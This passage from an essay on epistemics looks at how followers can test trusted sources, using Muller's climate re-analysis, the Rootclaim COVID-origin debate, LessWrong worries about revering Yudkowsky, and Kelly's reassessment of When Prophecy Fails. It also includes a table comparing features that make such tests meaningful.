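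His evidence for the warming is stronger than his evidence for its cause. Any of the four checks could have made the measured warming shrink or disappear. To find the cause, he compared the temperature curve with solar activity, population growth and simple mathematical curves, and found that carbon dioxide matched it best. He granted that a good match doesn't prove causation, and asked anyone with another explanation to match the data at least as well. He also kept the doubts he hadn't tested this way, including his rejection of the idea that global warming caused Hurricane Katrina.

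According to Occidental College, some of Muller's research money came from Charles Koch, a billionaire known for funding groups that dispute climate change. This makes the result more persuasive. Suppose a sceptic who hopes to find a serious flaw wrongly reports one in 30% of sound records and misses only 10% of real flaws. If he reports no flaw, the likelihood ratio in favour of the record is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. For a supporter who wrongly reports a flaw in only 5% of sound records but misses half the real flaws, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Joan would likewise learn more about the heart drug from a doctor who prescribes it despite distrusting its maker than from one who has always liked the company.

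Muller could check his belief himself because he had the training and about a dozen scientists to help him. Joan can't do this for the drug, but she can look for someone who has, and who published their data and computer programs as Muller's team did.

### A $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, which tries to settle disputed questions by assigning a likelihood ratio to each piece of evidence and multiplying the ratios. Rootclaim concluded that the COVID-19 virus had probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, and Peter Miller, a little-known programmer who thought people had caught the virus from animals, accepted. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote about being persuaded by gifted debaters, described the bet in *Practically-A-Book Review* (Astral Codex Ten,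 2024). He was paid $1,000 to hold the stakes, so he wasn't entirely an outsider.

Wilf and Miller chose two judges together, one trained in bacteriology and immunology and the other a mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate took place on video in three sessions. In each, both sides presented their case and then answered questions from the judges and each other for about three hours.

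Much of the dispute concerned a Wuhan seafood market where half of the first 40 known patients had been. Miller said that only about one person in 10,000 in the city worked there as a vendor, so a virus from a laboratory would be very unlikely to show up there first. Wilf answered that a crowded, badly ventilated market is a likely place for any virus to spread, and that later Chinese outbreaks had also begun in markets. Miller replied that infected goods had started those outbreaks, and that the virus had spread through the Wuhan market no faster than elsewhere. Miller had a harder time explaining why the pandemic began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory.

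Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander's estimate of the probability of an animal origin rose from about 50% to 90%. Wilf didn't change his mind, and by the end Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a laboratory leak a higher probability than before.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, argued that he lost the debate because he had been cautious. His side had avoided extreme numbers and Miller's had not, so judges who took something like an average would favour Miller. The arithmetic supports part of this complaint. Suppose each side has one piece of evidence worth 10,000 to 1, so the two cancel out. If Wilf claims only 20 to 1, to allow for mistakes in his reasoning, and Miller claims the full 10,000, a judge who accepts both figures gets odds of 500 to 1 for Miller. The two sides could have prevented this by agreeing beforehand how to treat extreme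 figures. But the judges said that their verdicts didn't rest on the calculations, and Alexander thought Miller's evidence had held up under questioning while Wilf's hadn't. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander added that Miller had not meant his most extreme odds seriously.

Miller may also have won partly because he was the better debater. He had an extraordinary memory for the studies, and Wilf wants future debates to be in writing so that quick recall matters less. In a betting market on who would win, the odds swung from Wilf to Miller as the videos appeared, but in a separate market on a laboratory leak, the probability fell only from about 70% to 60%. Some bettors may have thought Miller argued better without being right, though many probably never watched. Forecasters led by Philip Tetlock looked at the debate among other sources and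 put the chance of an animal origin at 75%.

The debate helped the audience more than it helped the loser, as Mill would have expected. If the host and a cardiologist debated the heart drug on similar terms, Joan would be more likely than the host to learn something.

### Readers who worried about their own admiration

Most followers never get a debate like this, so they have to check their favourite writer themselves. Some readers of LessWrong, a website about how to reason better, discussed this problem in 2009. In *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info*, Carl Shulman (2009) warned that readers would tend to overrate the site's founder and most prominent writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Shulman cited an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to ask or answer quiz questions. Observers rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, although they knew the roles were random. A blogger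 has the same advantage because he writes about what he knows, and so does Joan's host, who picks the topic of every episode.

Shulman advised readers to look for people who had reached the same ideas independently. For example, much of what Yudkowsky had written about free will and physics was already in a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. Finding the ideas elsewhere makes a favourite writer seem less exceptional. He also told readers to study rival views in their supporters' own words. He argued that a partisan magazine explains its opponents' views plausibly enough to satisfy readers' curiosity, but not well enough to tempt them. A reader who had heard nothing about the other side might at least wonder about its reasons.

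Yudkowsky accepted in the comments that he should do more to send readers to textbooks, but denied that some of the philosophers Shulman had named shared his views on ethics. He also thought academic philosophy was bad at separating good ideas from bad ones, and saw little point in referring people to ideas it hadn't sorted. Shulman replied that this was how an author would see it. Readers can't tell whether an author has good reasons for ignoring a field unless they check some randomly chosen claims against the leading rival views. If a fifth of the host's claims are wrong, Joan has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake by checking ten at random (1 − 0.8¹⁰), provided each check is reliable.

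One LessWrong reader described being wary of each new idea from Yudkowsky because many of the beliefs that made it sound right had also come from him. Joan has the same problem when she hears the host repeat a claim and mistakes it for agreement with her own view. Other readers were uneasy about agreeing with Yudkowsky on nearly everything and felt they needed to diversify their beliefs. Diversifying can also be a mistake, because someone who rejects a true claim just to look independent is still letting the writer determine what she believes.

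People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have worried that newcomers overestimate how much members revere its leading figures. Experienced members may have doubts about a respected person but keep quiet because the doubts are half-formed, hard to explain or hurtful. If each doubter speaks up only 5% of the time, a newcomer who meets twenty of them has a 36% chance of hearing no criticism at all (0.95²⁰). One proposed remedy is for leading members to disagree in public, so that newcomers know at least one respected person is wrong. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord did this when they debated whether the present is an unusually influential time in history.

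These discussions show that admirers can notice the problem, but nobody measured whether readers then checked more claims or trusted the writers less.

### Believers in a failed prophecy

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of followers whose leader turned out to be wrong. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that beings from other planets were sending her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. According to the book, the group had shown little interest in recruiting before the date. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that God had called off the disaster because her followers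 had spread so much light, and the group eagerly told the press. Psychologists long cited the case to show that committed believers hold a belief more strongly after events disprove it.

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared this account with Festinger's recently unsealed private papers. His *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) reports that the group was recruiting for months before the predicted date, through letters to magazines, a planned book and long talks with visiting teenagers. The group treated Riecken, one of the researchers, as a spiritual leader called Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he criticised Martin's first explanation, walked out, and came back saying that his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Because Riecken intervened, the researchers can't tell how the group would have behaved without him.

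The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defends the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Other researchers who studied groups with failed prophecies, including Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly found that the groups recruited less afterwards.

Kelly's evidence about the earlier recruiting and Riecken's interference is strong, but his claim that belief quickly died is less secure. He grants that members defended the new message for several days, and he found no record that Martin's two closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, ever recanted. Martin's remark to the magazine could have been an excuse rather than an admission. According to *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), a blog post that quotes the news site The Debrief,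 not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older view.

Martin and the Laugheads dropped the prophecy but went on believing in messages from space, and Martin later attracted new followers who seem to have known nothing about the flood. Joan is more likely to make a similar mistake than to become suddenly more devoted. She could quietly forget the host's recession forecast and still trust whatever he says next.

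Scholars also deferred to *When Prophecy Fails* for decades, although the book contained reasons to doubt it. It recorded 33 people at the Michigan meetings, only eight of them strongly committed. A year later, Festinger wrote that Martin's 25 to 30 followers had believed her completely. Kelly suggests that a postcard to Martin might have been enough to expose the story.

### What separates a test from a display

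An offer to debate can be just for show. Alexander describes a Holocaust-denying organisation that offered $50,000 to anyone who could prove that the Holocaust happened. When an Auschwitz survivor described seeing his family led to the gas chambers, the organisation refused to accept this as proof, and he had to sue to get the money. The offer had no independent judge, so the organisation could reject any evidence and keep boasting that nobody had won.

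The table compares the cases by five features that make a test harder to wriggle out of.

| Case | Precise claim | Terms fixed beforehand | Competent opponent | Public record | Judge | Who changed their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Klein | One agreed question | A joint article | Yes | The article | None | Both, on some points |
| Muller | Specific objections | Checks chosen by his own team | None, but outsiders could look for errors | Data and programs | None | Muller |
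| Wilf and Miller | Laboratory or animal origin | Stake, judges and format | Yes | Videos and written verdicts | Two, chosen by both sides | Many viewers, not Wilf |
| Martin's followers | A flood on a named date | Only the date | None | A misleading book and later the archive | The date itself | Most followers left |

The claim being tested should be precise, because a vague one can't fail. Martin's followers could see that no flood had come, but they had not agreed beforehand what that would mean, so she could offer her own explanation that night. Joan's fixed schedule keeps her from choosing a convenient moment for the test, but she should also write down in advance what result would lower her credence, and by how much.

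The opponent has to know the subject well enough to find a weakness. Before a debate, each side could take the ideological Turing test to show that it understands the other's case. A record lets people who weren't there check the result and keeps either side from changing the story later. A judge matters most when events won't settle the question, as with the origin of a virus.

Good judges are hard to find on many subjects. Alexander noted that a debate on whether the earth is flat would have no suitable judge, because sensible people have already made up their minds and the few who haven't are too odd to trust. Joan may face a milder version of this problem with the heart drug, because a judge who knows the trials probably has an opinion about them, and her host could call that opinion bias.

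Wilf didn't change his mind after a debate that had all five features, and Muller changed his without a judge or a rival. The features make the result more useful to other people, but they can't make the loser accept it.

People remember these cases because they are unusual, so they can't show how often such tests change people's minds. Suppose 1,000 people put a strong belief to a serious test, and 50 of them change their minds. If newspapers report a fifth of the changes but only one in 200 of the others, readers will hear of 10 people who changed and about 5 who didn't. They might conclude that two-thirds of such tests change people's minds, when the true figure is 5%. A sceptic who checks the temperature record and stays a sceptic gets less attention than Muller did, and so does someone who checks a belief and finds it was right.

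Kelly found a similar distortion in the research on failed prophecies. Scholars had often studied groups that survived, because groups that fall apart are harder to find, and concluded that failed prophecies seldom destroy a group. To find out how often tests change minds, a researcher would have to list people when they agree to a test, before anyone knows the result, and follow all of them.
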